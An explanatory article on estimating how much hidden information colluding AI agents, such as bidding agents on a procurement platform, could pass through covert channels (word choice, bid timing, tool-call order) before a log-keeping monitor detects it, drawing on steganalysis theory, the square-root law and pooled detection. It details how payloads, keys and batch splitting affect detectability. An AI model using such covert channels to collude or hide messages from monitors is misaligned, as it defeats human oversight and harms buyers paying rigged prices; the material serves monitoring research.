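# How much hidden information AI agents could exchange before long-term monitoring detects it

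## The question, the parties and the test for detection

Steganography hides a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a business email, so that an onlooker has no reason to suspect it is there. Steganalysis tries to detect such messages. Much of the research in both fields concerns digital images, but researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that write messages, use software tools and act for a person or a firm with little supervision. Agents that work side by side produce a great deal of ordinary output, any of which could serve as a cover, meaning output with room for hidden information. The hidden information is called the payload and is measured in bits. A monitor that keeps its records can combine traces that are too weak to show that any single message hides something. The question is how large a payload the agents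 could pass before the combined traces reveal that they are doing so.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a public procurement platform where AI agents submit bids for competing suppliers. Some of the agents agree on who will win each round and at what price, without ever sending a message about it. They need to share only a little information, and they convey it through the wording of a bid, its arrival time or the order in which an agent looks things up. The operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models and sees a series of well-formed bids.

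The amount of information is small. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so two bits are enough to pick a winner among four firms, and three bits are enough for eight. Picking a winner among four firms in each of a hundred rounds takes 200 bits, about as much information as 25 typed characters.

Human bidders have done the same thing with cruder means. In a US auction of radio spectrum, some firms ended a bid with the market number of a related licence to tell rivals where to bid and where to stay away. Cramton and Schwartz's *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* found that the small fraction of bidders who commonly used such codes and retaliatory bids won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for what they won. Ordinary procurement involves even larger sums. Halvorson's *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (2026) reports that the US federal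 government committed about $793 billion through contracts in fiscal year 2025, and notes that when bids are rigged, they still arrive and the paperwork still looks compliant. AI agents are already negotiating supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic described an increase in real-world dealings between agents as imminent.

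Some collusion involves no hidden payload, so an estimate of hidden bits does not measure it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that discuss their strategy openly, agents that drift into a common strategy just by watching one another's prices, and agents that signal through covert channels. It cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose roughly 36% in markets of two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. So even if a monitor proved that two bidding agents had exchanged no hidden bits, the government could still be paying too much.

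### The prisoners' problem

Research on hidden messages usually starts from a prison story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, and they may write to each other only if the warden reads everything. In the version in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), the warden moves them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, so their letters have to carry the plan and still pass for ordinary letters. The steganography literature calls the prisoners Alice and Bob and the monitor the Warden.

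The parts carry over to the procurement platform fairly easily. The sender is the agent that submits a bid, and the receivers are its partners, which look up the bid afterwards. The cover is the bid, its timing and any tool calls around it. The payload is the name of the next winner. The Warden is whoever runs the platform, or an auditor who gets the logs.

The shared key is the secret that lets the receiver find and read the payload. Cachin assumes, as cryptographers generally do, that the monitor knows the whole method and lacks only this key. Prisoners can agree on a key before their arrest, but it is less obvious how agents of different firms would come to share one. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists what the two sides need in common. At a minimum, they need the same idea of which features of the output carry information, and matching rules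 for writing and reading it. The methods that are hardest to detect also need a shared string of random bits. Agents may be able to arrive at the simpler conventions without communicating, if each picks the most obvious option. A lack of earlier contact between two agents is therefore weak evidence that they have no convention.

Motwani and colleagues also sort monitors by what they can do. A passive monitor only reads, while an active one can add its own messages to the channel or alter the agents. Some passive monitors see only the messages, and others can also inspect the agents' internal states and rerun the agents. An operator that hosts agents of rival firms will normally be the weakest kind of monitor, a passive one that sees only the messages, and the estimate assumes a monitor of this kind.

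In Cachin's model, the sender is either active or inactive. If Alice sends a series of connected messages and hides something in only one of them, she counts as active, and the test applies to the whole series. This suits an operator who wants to judge whether an agent is hiding information, but it does not show which bid to examine.

### Detecting, reading and stopping

A monitor might want to know that a payload exists, or to read it, or to keep it from arriving. Success at one of these jobs does not bring success at the others. If the sender encrypts the payload before hiding it, the monitor can be sure that it is there and have no idea what it says. An operator that rewrites every bid before passing it on might destroy a payload that nobody suspected. (Motwani and colleagues advise against relying on this, because a paraphrase leaves choices of meaning intact and often makes the agents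 worse at their work.)

The estimate concerns only detection. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* likewise defines the Warden's aim as deducing that hidden information is present, without decoding it. In a later talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), Ker replaced the usual question of how much one can hide undetectably with the question of how much is reliably detectable. That question can be answered only after fixing the source of covers, the method of hiding and a limit on the risk of being caught. Even then, the answer is hard to get because it must hold against every detector that anyone could build, so testing the detectors on the market is not enough. The problem becomes manageable with a measure of difference that limits how well any detector can perform.

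### False alarms, missed detections and relative entropy

A monitor can make two kinds of error. The probability that it accuses an honest sender (a false alarm) is α. The probability that it clears a sender hiding a payload (a missed detection) is β, so the probability that it catches such a sender is 1 − β.

A monitor can eliminate missed detections by accusing every sender, or false alarms by accusing none. It could also ignore the evidence and accuse 1% of senders at random, which would give an α of 0.01 and catch 1% of the guilty. Random accusation is the right benchmark because a monitor has learned something from the output only to the extent that its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

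How far it can do so depends on how different the two kinds of output are. Let P₀(x) be the probability that an honest sender produces the output x, and P₁(x) the probability that a sender with a payload produces it. Cachin proposed to measure the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between them:

D = Σ P₀(x) · ln [ P₀(x) / P₁(x) ]

The sum runs over all possible outputs. The logarithm is the weight of evidence that a single output x gives for honesty, positive if honest senders produce x more often and negative if they produce it less often. D is the average of that weight over honest output. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive if they differ. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value. Natural logarithms give D in nats. Cachin used base 2, which gives bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). These bits measure evidence,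 not the size of the payload.

A small example gives a feel for the scale. Suppose honest agents open half their messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and a payload tilts the choice so that 55% of messages open with "Hello". Then

D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ −0.048 + 0.053 ≈ 0.005 nats.

Cachin calls a method ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero, in which case the monitor can do no better than guessing at random. A sender could reach zero by imitating honest output exactly, but it would have to know exactly what honest output looks like.

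### Why no test can beat the ceiling

Any test a monitor runs divides all possible records into a set A, on which the monitor accuses the sender, and the rest, on which it does not. An honest sender produces a record in A with probability α, the false-alarm probability, and a sender with a payload produces one with probability 1 − β.

Now compare the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of records, and look for the set where they disagree most. The size of that disagreement is the total variation between the two distributions, TV for short. Since A is one of the sets in the comparison, its own disagreement cannot be larger:

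(1 − β) − α ≤ TV

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) use a stronger result in their study of hidden radio transmissions, *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. For the test with the smallest total error, α + β equals exactly 1 − TV, so a monitor using that test reaches the limit.

Total variation is awkward to calculate for a long record. Relative entropy is much easier, because for independent messages it adds up: *n* messages with the same D have a relative entropy of *n* times D. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures, TV ≤ √(D/2), and putting it into the line above gives the ceiling:

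1 − β ≤ α + √(D/2)

Ghanem's example for colluding agents uses D = 0.005 nats. D/2 is then 0.0025 and its square root is 0.05, so the monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the monitor falsely flags 1% of honest senders, it catches at most 6% of senders with a payload, and better software cannot raise that limit if the evidence stays the same.

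The greeting example shows how close a monitor can come. It has the same relative entropy, and a monitor that accuses every sender of a "Hello" has α = 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.55, which is the full 5 points. It also accuses half of all honest agents. To bring α down to 0.01, the monitor would have to pick out one "Hello" in fifty at random, and its detection rate would fall to 1.1%. The simple ceiling of 6% is far too generous here. Cachin gives a tighter one, which in nats reads

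α · ln[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) · ln[(1 − α)/β] ≤ D

At α = 0.01 and D = 0.005, it limits the detection rate to about 2.3%. For a monitor that never accuses an honest sender, the limit at the same D is 0.5%. The square-root form is easier to remember and calculate, but it overstates how much a monitor can detect at the low false-alarm rates that a real operator needs.

D has to cover everything the monitor uses to reach one verdict. If a verdict rests on a single message with 0.005 nats, the monitor can do little better than guessing. If it rests on 100 independent messages with 0.005 nats each, D is 0.5 and the ceiling rises to α + 0.5. At 400 messages the ceiling exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability of detection.

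A small D protects the sender against every monitor, including those nobody has built, but a large D doesn't guarantee that the monitor in place will detect anything, because it may be looking at the wrong features. Cachin notes that processing the data can never increase the relative entropy, so a monitor that reduces messages to word counts can lose part of the difference but cannot add to it. An ideal monitor would probably have missed a payload calculated from the ceiling, and a real one may well have missed more, so the calculated payload is a minimum estimate of what a monitor could have missed.

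### What "detected" means

When hiding is imperfect, almost any payload slightly raises the chance of an accusation. No natural threshold separates a hidden payload from a detected one, so someone has to choose a standard. The literature has several, and they lead to different answers about how much can be hidden.

Ker's 2010 talk sets a minimum for each of the two error rates and treats a payload as safe as long as no detector can get both false alarms and missed detections below their minimums at the same time. For instance, one might call a sender detectable once some monitor can achieve a false-alarm rate of α = 0.01 together with a missed-detection rate of β = 0.1. This standard fits practical decisions well, but it requires choosing two numbers, and people can disagree about both.

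In the earlier work on batches of images, Ker fixed the rate of missed detections at 50% and reported the corresponding false-alarm rate. Ker called this measure rather unusual but used it because it keeps the mathematics tractable and summarises most detectors well in a single figure. As a monitor tolerates more false alarms, its detection rate tends to stay near zero and then jump to well above half, so the important thing is where the jump comes. The false-alarm rate also shows how certain the Warden can be of having caught the right person.

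In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) measure detection by the average of the two error rates, ½(α + β), at the threshold that minimizes it. This average is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect detector. In their experiments, they increased the payload until the Warden's average error was 0.2. They note that a sender could equally use another measure, such as the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

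To see how much the choice of standard matters, suppose the monitor's scores for honest senders follow a bell curve, and a payload shifts that curve to the right without changing its shape. Dworetzky and Fridrich model detector scores for individual images similarly. Each standard can then be expressed as the distance between the original and shifted curves, in standard deviations of the honest score.

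| Standard for "detected" | Distance between the curves | Share of guilty senders caught at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of 0.2 | 1.68 | 26% |
| α = 0.01 at 50% missed detections | 2.33 | 50% |
| α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 together | 3.61 | 90% |

If every hidden bit moves the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sender reaches the three limits at about 17, 23 and 36 bits. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, even though the evidence and the monitor are the same in all three cases. On these curves, an average error of 0.2 comes from α = β = 0.2, so a monitor run at that threshold would accuse one honest sender in five. That measure is useful for comparing hiding methods in a laboratory, but it describes a working alarm poorly. An operator does better to set α first, based on how many false accusations its staff can investigate, and then decide what chance of a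 miss it can accept.

α comes first because monitoring can involve so many tests. An operator that tests 10,000 honest agents at α = 0.01 will falsely accuse about 100 of them. If another ten agents do hide something and the monitor catches half, only five of the roughly 105 suspects will have hidden anything. Ker describes the same problem with a suspect's hard disk full of pictures. If investigators test every picture, they will inevitably get many positives, even if the owner has never hidden anything. Records of AI agents can be far larger. In 2026 Anthropic searched its own transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, not hidden messages, and the wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Testing each one for hidden messages at α = 0.01 would have flagged about 4.8 million by mistake, and even α = 0.00001 would have flagged about 4,800.

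Lowering α would help, but a single cover rarely holds enough evidence to allow it. Ker considered false-alarm rates around 0.00001 unachievable for one image, leaving aside deeply flawed hiding methods and enormous covers such as whole films. To reach such a low rate, a monitor has to combine evidence from many covers into one verdict.

### The inputs of an estimate

An estimate of what agents could have hidden needs six inputs:

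- The amount of cover, which is the number of messages, bids or tool calls that the agents produced and the monitor saw. Messages outside the monitor's view could carry a payload too, but they add nothing to its evidence.
- The risk standard, in the form of a false-alarm rate α and a missed-detection rate β. Both belong to a verdict, so the estimate has to say whether the monitor judges a message, an agent or a whole fleet.
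- The shift per bit, *s*, which is how far one hidden bit moves the monitor's score for a message, in standard deviations of the honest score. Someone has to measure it, by putting known payloads into ordinary output and running the monitor on the result. A value for one hiding method need not hold for another.
- The growth exponent, γ, which is the power of the amount of cover with which the safe payload grows, the safe payload being the most that a sender can hide within the risk standard. Under the square-root law, the standard result for imperfect hiding, γ is 0.5 and four times the cover allows twice the payload. If γ were 1, it would allow four times the payload.
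- The length of time over which the monitor pools its records. Dworetzky and Fridrich have the sender plan for a Warden who may analyse every image the sender will ever send. An operator that deletes its logs each month, or starts a fresh test with every session, has much less to work with.
- The quality of the baseline, meaning the monitor's model of what honest output looks like. Honest bids change with the price of steel and the wording of the tender, and a monitor that does not allow for this may take a busy week for a conspiracy. Cachin regarded the accuracy of the model as the crucial issue for any formal treatment. Encrypted text is perfectly secure by the formula if honest messages are strings of random bits, Cachin pointed out, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

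## Calculating the safe payload in one long record

The simplest case has one agent, one long record and a monitor with an exact model of how honest agents behave. The record consists of *n* cover elements, which are places where the agent has a choice of what to write, such as a greeting, a synonym, the last digit of a price or the brightness of a pixel in an image. To hide a payload, the agent changes a fraction *f* of the elements, making *n·f* changes in total.

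The number of changes a sender can safely make grows only with the square root of *n*. Filler (2011) reports in *Imperfect Stegosystems* that the security researcher Ross Anderson suspected a similar limit in 1996. A warden with more text can estimate its normal statistics more precisely, Anderson reasoned, so the share that a sender can safely alter keeps shrinking, perhaps to zero. Ker conjectured the square-root relationship in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006.

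### Why the safe number of changes grows with √n

Suppose honest agents open 28% of their messages with "Hi" and 72% with "Hello", choosing independently each time. A sender hides information by swapping the greeting in some messages. Because most greetings are "Hello", most swaps change "Hello" to "Hi", and each swap adds an average of 0.44 "Hi"s (0.72 − 0.28).

In a million honest messages, the expected number of "Hi"s is 280,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 · 0.28 · 0.72), or about 449. A hundred swaps raise the expected count by 44, about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the monitor has almost no chance of detecting them.

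If the record grows to 100 million messages and the sender still swaps one greeting in 10,000, it makes 10,000 swaps and raises the count by 4,400. The standard deviation has grown only tenfold, to about 4,490, so the trace is about one standard deviation. At ten billion messages, it is about ten standard deviations and easy to detect. The trace grows in proportion to *n·f*, but the natural noise grows only with √*n*. To hold the trace at a tenth of a standard deviation, the sender can make only about 1,000 swaps in 100 million messages.

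Relative entropy, D, gives the same result for any kind of element. D is at its minimum of zero when *f* is zero, so the curve of D against *f* starts out flat, and for small *f* it rises with the square of *f*. For one element,

D ≈ ½ · f² · I

The constant I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the output respond when a sender begins to make changes. Write P_f(x) for the probability of the value x when the sender changes a fraction *f*. Then

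I = Σ P₀(x) · [ d ln P_f(x) / df ]², with the derivative taken at f = 0.

For an element with two possible values, the formula simplifies to *I* = (*p* − *q*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of "Hi" among honest greetings and *q* is its share among the changed ones. In the example, *p* is 0.28 and *q* is 0.72, which gives *I* ≈ 0.96. The calculations below use *I* = 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

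Relative entropy adds up over independent elements, so for the whole record

D ≈ ½ · n · f² · I

and solving for the number of changes gives

n · f = √(2 · D · n / I)

With I = 1 and D = 0.005 nats, the sender can make 100 changes in a cover of one million elements and 1,000 changes in a cover of 100 million. Making the cover 100 times longer allows only ten times as many changes, so the fraction of elements changed falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

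Fisher information also limits how well a monitor can estimate the number of changes. Any unbiased estimate of *f* has a standard error of at least 1/√(n·I). For a million elements and I = 1, that minimum is 0.001, or 1,000 changes, so such an estimate can't reliably distinguish 100 changes from none.

If honest agents used both greetings equally often, random swaps would not change the shares, so counting greetings would never reveal anything and the Fisher information, I, would be zero. If honest agents never wrote "Hiya", a single "Hiya" would expose the sender. I would then be infinite, and the square-root formula would not apply. Between these extremes, a hiding method with a quarter of the Fisher information allows twice as many changes.

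### What other risk standards allow

A limit of 0.005 nats is very strict. Filler shows that for small *f* and large *n*, the score of the best possible test follows a bell curve, and a payload moves the curve by *f*·√(n·I) standard deviations. Each of the earlier standards for "detected" can be stated as a distance between the curves with and without a payload, so each converts directly into a number of changes.

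| Standard | Distance between the curves | Safe changes in 1 million elements | Safe changes in 100 million elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.005 nats | 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average error of 0.2 | 1.68 | 1,680 | 16,800 |
| α = 0.01 at 50% missed detections | 2.33 | 2,330 | 23,300 |
| α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 together | 3.61 | 3,610 | 36,100 |

At 100 changes in a million, the best possible monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 1.3% of senders. That is a sensible limit for a sender who must never be caught. The lower rows of the table, which allow up to 36 times as many changes, are more useful for estimating what a monitor could plausibly have missed. In every row, the number of changes is proportional to the square root of the record's length, and only the constant of proportionality differs.

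### The theorem and its proof

The square-root law is a statement about what happens as the record grows without limit. In the version that Ker and Filler both prove, the elements are independent bits, and the outcome depends on how fast the number of changes grows:

- If it grows faster than √n, some detector eventually becomes as accurate as anyone likes, with both error rates close to zero.
- If it grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.
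- If it grows in step with √n, D settles near a constant. The risk neither vanishes nor becomes a certainty, and the sender can set it by choosing the constant.

To prove that a fast-growing payload fails, we need only one detector that catches it, and even a very crude one is enough. This detector counts the ones in the record (the "Hi"s, in the example) and flags the record if the count is more than halfway from the honest average to the average with a payload. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, shows that the false-alarm rate is below 4/(n·f²·I) and the missed-detection rate is below nearly the same figure. Both rates go to zero if *n·f²* grows without limit, that is, if *n·f* grows faster than √n. For a million elements with I = 1, the inequality guarantees error rates of at most about 1% once the sender has made 20,000 changes,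 though the table shows that a good monitor needs far fewer.

The proof that a slow-growing payload is safe has to cover every detector, so it uses the upper bound that relative entropy, D, places on detection. If *n·f²* goes to zero, so does D, and the detection rate of any test falls towards its false-alarm rate.

A monitor that keeps the whole record will therefore eventually catch a sender that hides information at a constant rate, however low. This also makes rates a poor way to report results. Filler points out that the same payload per pixel is easier to detect in a large image than in a small one, so figures from two image collections may not be comparable. Similarly, if a monitor misses an agent that alters 1% of 1,000 messages, an operator can conclude very little about whether it would miss one that alters 1% of a million.

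### Records whose elements depend on each other

The elements of real output depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and an agent that has just written "Hello" may well write it again. The simplest model of this dependence is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for each element depend on the element before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for chains whose statistics stay the same throughout the record, provided the sender changes each element independently of the others.

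The detector in the proof picks two values, counts how often one directly follows the other, and compares the result with the honest frequency. The noise in this count still grows with √n because the dependence between elements of a Markov chain fades quickly with distance. The rest of the argument is much the same as before.

Dependence between successive outputs can help the monitor. Suppose agents use "Hi" and "Hello" equally often, but repeat their last greeting 80% of the time. Swapping 1% of the greetings at random leaves the totals unchanged, so a monitor that counts single greetings detects nothing. But the share of repeated greetings falls from 80% to about 78.8%, which a monitor that counts pairs can detect in a long enough record. Filler points out more generally that a hiding method which preserves the Markov model will probably still disturb some longer-range pattern. The value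 of I depends on how the output is modeled, and too simple a model makes hiding look safer than it is.

Filler encountered a likely example of this. Calculations with a Markov model of images suggested that digital scans hide changes best, as expected, because scans are noisy. They also suggested, unexpectedly, that images once compressed as JPEGs hide changes better than raw camera images. Filler's explanation is that JPEG compression leaves patterns over distances longer than one pixel, while the model includes only dependencies between direct neighbours. Agents' messages surely contain patterns that span more than one choice, so the same mistake would be easy to make with them.

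### From changes to bits

The law limits the number of changes a sender can make, but each change can carry two bits on average. If the sender writes one bit into each element it uses, the element already has the right value half the time, so only half of those elements need to change. With D = 0.005 and I = 1, the 100 changes in a million elements carry 200 bits, which is what four bidding agents need to pick a winner in each of a hundred rounds.

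Filler coined the term "root rate" for the payload that a method can carry per square root of the cover size at a given level of detectability. It equals the number of bits per change divided by √I, and the safe payload is

root rate × √(2 · D · n)

In the example, the root rate is 2, and 2 × √10,000 gives the same 200 bits. Like bits per second for an ordinary channel, the root rate lets researchers compare imperfect hiding methods and kinds of cover regardless of the record's length. It depends on the Fisher information, which Ker notes that researchers can estimate from real images, although the computation is demanding.

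A cleverer sender can get more out of each change, because the choice of which element to change also carries information. A sender that changes at most one of seven elements has eight options (one of the seven, or none), and eight options are worth three bits. In a long record there are vastly more options. The number of ways to change at most *n·f* out of *n* elements is no more than 2 to the power n·H(f), where H is the binary entropy:

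H(f) = −f · log₂ f − (1 − f) · log₂(1 − f)

The payload can therefore be at most n·H(f) bits. For a million elements and 100 changes, *f* is 0.0001, H(f) is about 0.00147, and the limit is about 1,470 bits, or nearly 15 bits per change. For 100 million elements and 1,000 changes, the limit is about 18,050 bits, or 18 per change.

Each change carries more bits in a longer record because there are more places to put it. The number of bits per change grows with the logarithm of *n*, which gives the law its √n·log n form. The number of changes still grows as √n, so the payload grows slightly faster than √n. In the example, a cover 100 times as long allows about 12 times the payload instead of 10 times, so the growth exponent γ is effectively 0.54 over that range.

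The gap between 200 and 1,470 bits matters more than the slightly faster growth for judging what a monitor could have missed. The lower figure applies to agents that have agreed on a simple convention, and the higher one is a limit for agents with the best possible code. Without evidence about how sophisticated the agents are, a cautious estimate should use the higher figure.

### Tests on real images

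The proofs assume simplified mathematical covers and, in one half, an ideal monitor, so experiments are needed to test whether the law describes real covers and detectors. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three hiding methods and four detection methods on digital images, some stored as pixels and some as JPEGs. They varied the size of both the image and the payload and found close agreement with a square-root law.

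Filler reprints one of their results, from a test of the hiding method used by F5, a well-known program that hides data in the numerical coefficients JPEG files store in place of pixels. The images had between roughly 16,000 and 250,000 usable coefficients. For each size, the experimenters searched for the largest payload that kept the detector's average error at a fixed level. The payload grew as *n*^0.532 at an average error of 0.1 and as *n*^0.535 at 0.25. Proportional growth would have given an exponent of 1. Over this range, √n·log n growth would have given an exponent of about 0.59 and √n growth 0.5, so the fitted values lie between the two forms of the law, closer to the plain square root.

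Hiding and detection methods both improved over the following decade. Newer hiding methods put their changes in the busy parts of an image, such as foliage or a crowded street, where detectors have more trouble finding them. Newer detectors use many more measurements of each image. Vlasov (2019) repeated the JPEG experiments with these newer methods in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*. The hiding method was J-UNIWARD, then among the best available, and the detector used 22,510 measurements per image, compared with 274 for the 2008 JPEG detector.

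Vlasov used two collections of images. One contained 9,539 photographs taken by one person with one camera, and the other contained 10,000 images, most of them from seven cameras. Vlasov cropped each image towards its centre to produce ten sizes for the first collection and eight for the second. As image size increased, the payload either stayed constant or grew with √N, √N·log N or N, where N is the number of pixels. Vlasov set these four rules to give the same payload at one middle size, where the detector's average error was expected to be around 20%, and repeated everything with payloads 30% smaller and 30% larger.

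The results matched the law in both collections. As the images grew, detection became less accurate with a constant payload and more accurate with a payload proportional to N. Accuracy stayed roughly level under the two square-root rules, and was flatter under √N·log N, as expected for a hiding method that codes its payload efficiently.

The evidence against proportional growth is strong because the payload under that rule differed greatly from the payload under the square-root rules. Excluding the smallest size, which Vlasov treated as an outlier, the images in the first collection grew about 8.5-fold in pixels. The payload grew by the same factor under proportional growth, but only 2.9-fold under √N. The evidence for √N·log N over √N is much weaker. The payload grew 3.4-fold under √N·log N, and the two square-root rules differed by less than 10% at every size. Vlasov ran the detector once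 for each point and gave no error bars, whereas the 2008 study used 100 runs. A small difference in slope could easily be noise, although it appeared in both collections.

The experiments also show that the constant has to be measured separately for each kind of cover. With the same hiding method and detector, and at an average error of about 20%, the single-camera photographs could hold about 40 bits per square root of a pixel, while the mixed collection could hold only about 27. There is no reason to expect a constant from photographs to hold for procurement bids, and even two fleets of agents could easily differ as much as these two sets of photographs did.

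### How long the shared key must be

These calculations assume that the monitor lacks the shared key and so does not know where in the record the payload is. If the key is too short, the monitor can try every possible key, and the square-root law no longer protects the sender.

If the 200-bit payload occupies 200 of the million greetings, but the agents could have picked only 1,000 possible sets of positions, their key is about ten bits long. The monitor checks each set in turn. In the right one, about half of the greetings are "Hi", because the payload looks like random bits. The monitor finds about 100 "Hi"s where it expects 56, which is nearly seven standard deviations too many. The counts in the 999 wrong sets will vary by chance, but even the most extreme will usually stay within about four standard deviations of 56, so the monitor can easily spot the payload that it couldn't detect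 in the full count.

A longer key helps hide the payload because it gives the monitor more wrong sets to search, and the most extreme of them looks more suspicious. For a payload that occupies *m* elements and a key of *k* bits, the trace in the right set grows with *m*, while the largest chance deviation among the wrong sets grows roughly with √(k·m). The trace therefore stays hidden only if *k* grows at least in proportion to *m*, a condition Ker proved necessary for a square-root law to hold. The early proofs implicitly assumed a key longer than the payload itself, because they let the sender choose freely among all possible positions and the key would have to tell the receiver which ones were chosen.

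In Bash and colleagues' summary of the later research, the sender must either use a key proportional in length to the message or encrypt the message before hiding it.

The condition matters most when AI agents have no prearranged key. If two agents reach a convention by each picking the most obvious option, there may be only a few dozen plausible conventions, and a monitor can test them all. The square-root formula would then overstate how much the agents could hide from a monitor that ran those tests. If a single developer built the agents, or they had an earlier private channel, a long key is easy to arrange and the formula still applies.

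### The same law for hidden radio signals

Radio engineers derived the same square root limit from a different model. In the model of Bash and colleagues, Alice sends a radio signal so weak that the warden may mistake it for noise in the warden's own receiver. There is no cover to alter, and *n* is the number of times that Alice can use the channel. The signal's power corresponds to *f*. It must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the total message can then grow with √n. If Alice tries to send more, either the warden detects the signal or the intended recipient cannot read it reliably. Like Ker's, this half of the proof relies on a very simple detector, in this case a meter that measures the total power received.

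Both laws follow from relative entropy rising with the square of a small disturbance, but only one has a log factor. A digital image or text message arrives exactly as the sender left it, so the position of every change can carry information. A radio signal arrives with added noise, so the sender has to use part of the signal to correct errors, which removes the log factor and leaves √n.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, worked out the exact constant for a warden who knows everything about the transmission except the message and any secret key. For long transmissions, the largest hidden message in bits is

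(noise at the warden ÷ noise at the receiver) × √(D · n) / ln 2

With equal noise on both sides and D = 0.005, a million uses of the channel carry about 102 bits. A noiseless channel with 100 changes in a million elements could carry up to 1,470 bits. The relevant noise on the warden's side is what remains after the warden subtracts every signal it can predict, so agents can hide less information from a better-informed warden.

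Agents can use both kinds of channel. The wording of a bid normally arrives intact, so the estimate should include the log factor. Arrival times are subject to random delays, so the radio version fits them better. An operator can also add noise deliberately, for instance by releasing bids after a random delay. By the same reasoning, this would reduce the payload even if the operator never detected anything.

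### Assumptions that real records break

Ker acknowledges that the simplest theorem is artificial. It assumes that covers are independent random bits, which real photographs and business emails are not. It also treats changes as independent of each other, which cannot be quite right for a payload of fixed size. Each time the sender uses one position, it has one fewer left to choose, so every other position becomes slightly less likely to be used. Ker fixed this second problem with a version of the proof in which the sender chooses a fixed number of positions at random.

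Proving the law for more realistic covers took longer. In 2010 Ker conjectured that it holds for all Markov random fields in which the influence of one element on another fades quickly with distance. In a Markov random field, an element can depend on several neighbours at once, as a pixel does on those above, below and beside it. By 2017 Ker had proved the law for a class of such fields, as Vlasov reports. The class includes Markov chains whose rules vary from place to place, which brings the theorem closer to the records of agents, whose habits change with the task. The theorem still does not cover every kind of dependence. For example, an agent that copies its opening paragraph from a template it used a month ago creates a longer-range dependence than these models are built for.

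The theorem also assumes that the monitor has perfect knowledge of honest output and that the sender knows too little to imitate it. Filler argues that the first assumption can be weakened, because the square root law applies whenever the monitor can build any detector that works better than chance, even with incomplete knowledge of honest output. The second assumption is essential, because the law would not limit a sender that could match honest output exactly, and that sender's payload could grow in proportion to the length of the record.

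## Pooling weak evidence from many messages

A monitor can run a detector on each message that AI agents send, but it then has to combine thousands of scores, each almost uninformative alone, into a single verdict. Ker posed this problem in 2006 for a suspect with a hard disk full of pictures. Someone hiding information there would naturally split the payload into small pieces and put a little in each of many pictures. Ker asked whether this is the safest way to divide it, and how investigators should combine the pictures' scores. Splitting one payload across many pictures or messages is called batch embedding, and combining their scores into one verdict is called pooled detection (pooled steganalysis in the literature).

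### The set-up

A sender has *n* covers of equal size. It picks a share *r* of them at random, fills each of those to a share *p* of its capacity and leaves the others alone. As a share of total capacity, the payload is then

B = r · p

With 1,000 covers and B = 1%, the sender can fill ten covers completely, fill a hundred to 10%, or fill every cover to 1%. Ker assumes both sides know *n* from the start, which is seldom true for a monitor watching live traffic.

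The detector scores each cover by estimating how full it is, and the scores of honest covers scatter around zero. Ker assumes that a payload shifts the scores without changing how they scatter, so the scores of covers filled to 10% scatter around 0.1 in the same way. This "shift hypothesis" was roughly true of one popular detector for covers up to 80% full, and less true of another. Dworetzky and Fridrich report that it fails for modern machine-learning detectors, because the same payload shifts the score of one image much more than that of another. They assume only that, for a given scene, a payload shifts the average score without changing the noise around it.

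The shape of the noise matters a great deal. Ker found that the scores of clean pictures often followed Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. With the typical values of about 0.01 for the spread and about two degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails), about one clean picture in 200 appears to be more than 10% full. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, this would practically never happen.

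### Three ways to combine the scores

The crudest rule is to count the positive scores. About half of all honest scores are positive, so the monitor expects *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √n/2, and accuses the sender if the count is too high. This works whatever the shape of the noise, as long as it is symmetric about zero. Write Ψ(p) for the chance that a cover filled to a share *p* gets a positive score. A payload then raises the count by

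2 · √n · B · (Ψ(p) − ½) / p

standard deviations. The last factor shrinks as *p* grows, so against this rule the sender does best to fill as few covers as possible.

With Ker's typical values, detection depends heavily on how the sender divides the hidden information among covers. If the sender fills ten covers out of 1,000, all ten get positive scores, but about five of them would have been positive anyway. The count therefore rises by about five, and its standard deviation is almost 16, so the monitor can't distinguish the rise from chance. If the sender spreads the same amount of information evenly, filling 1% of every cover, each score rises by only 0.01, but that turns many slightly negative scores positive. The monitor then counts about 789 positives where it expects 500, which is 18 standard deviations too many.

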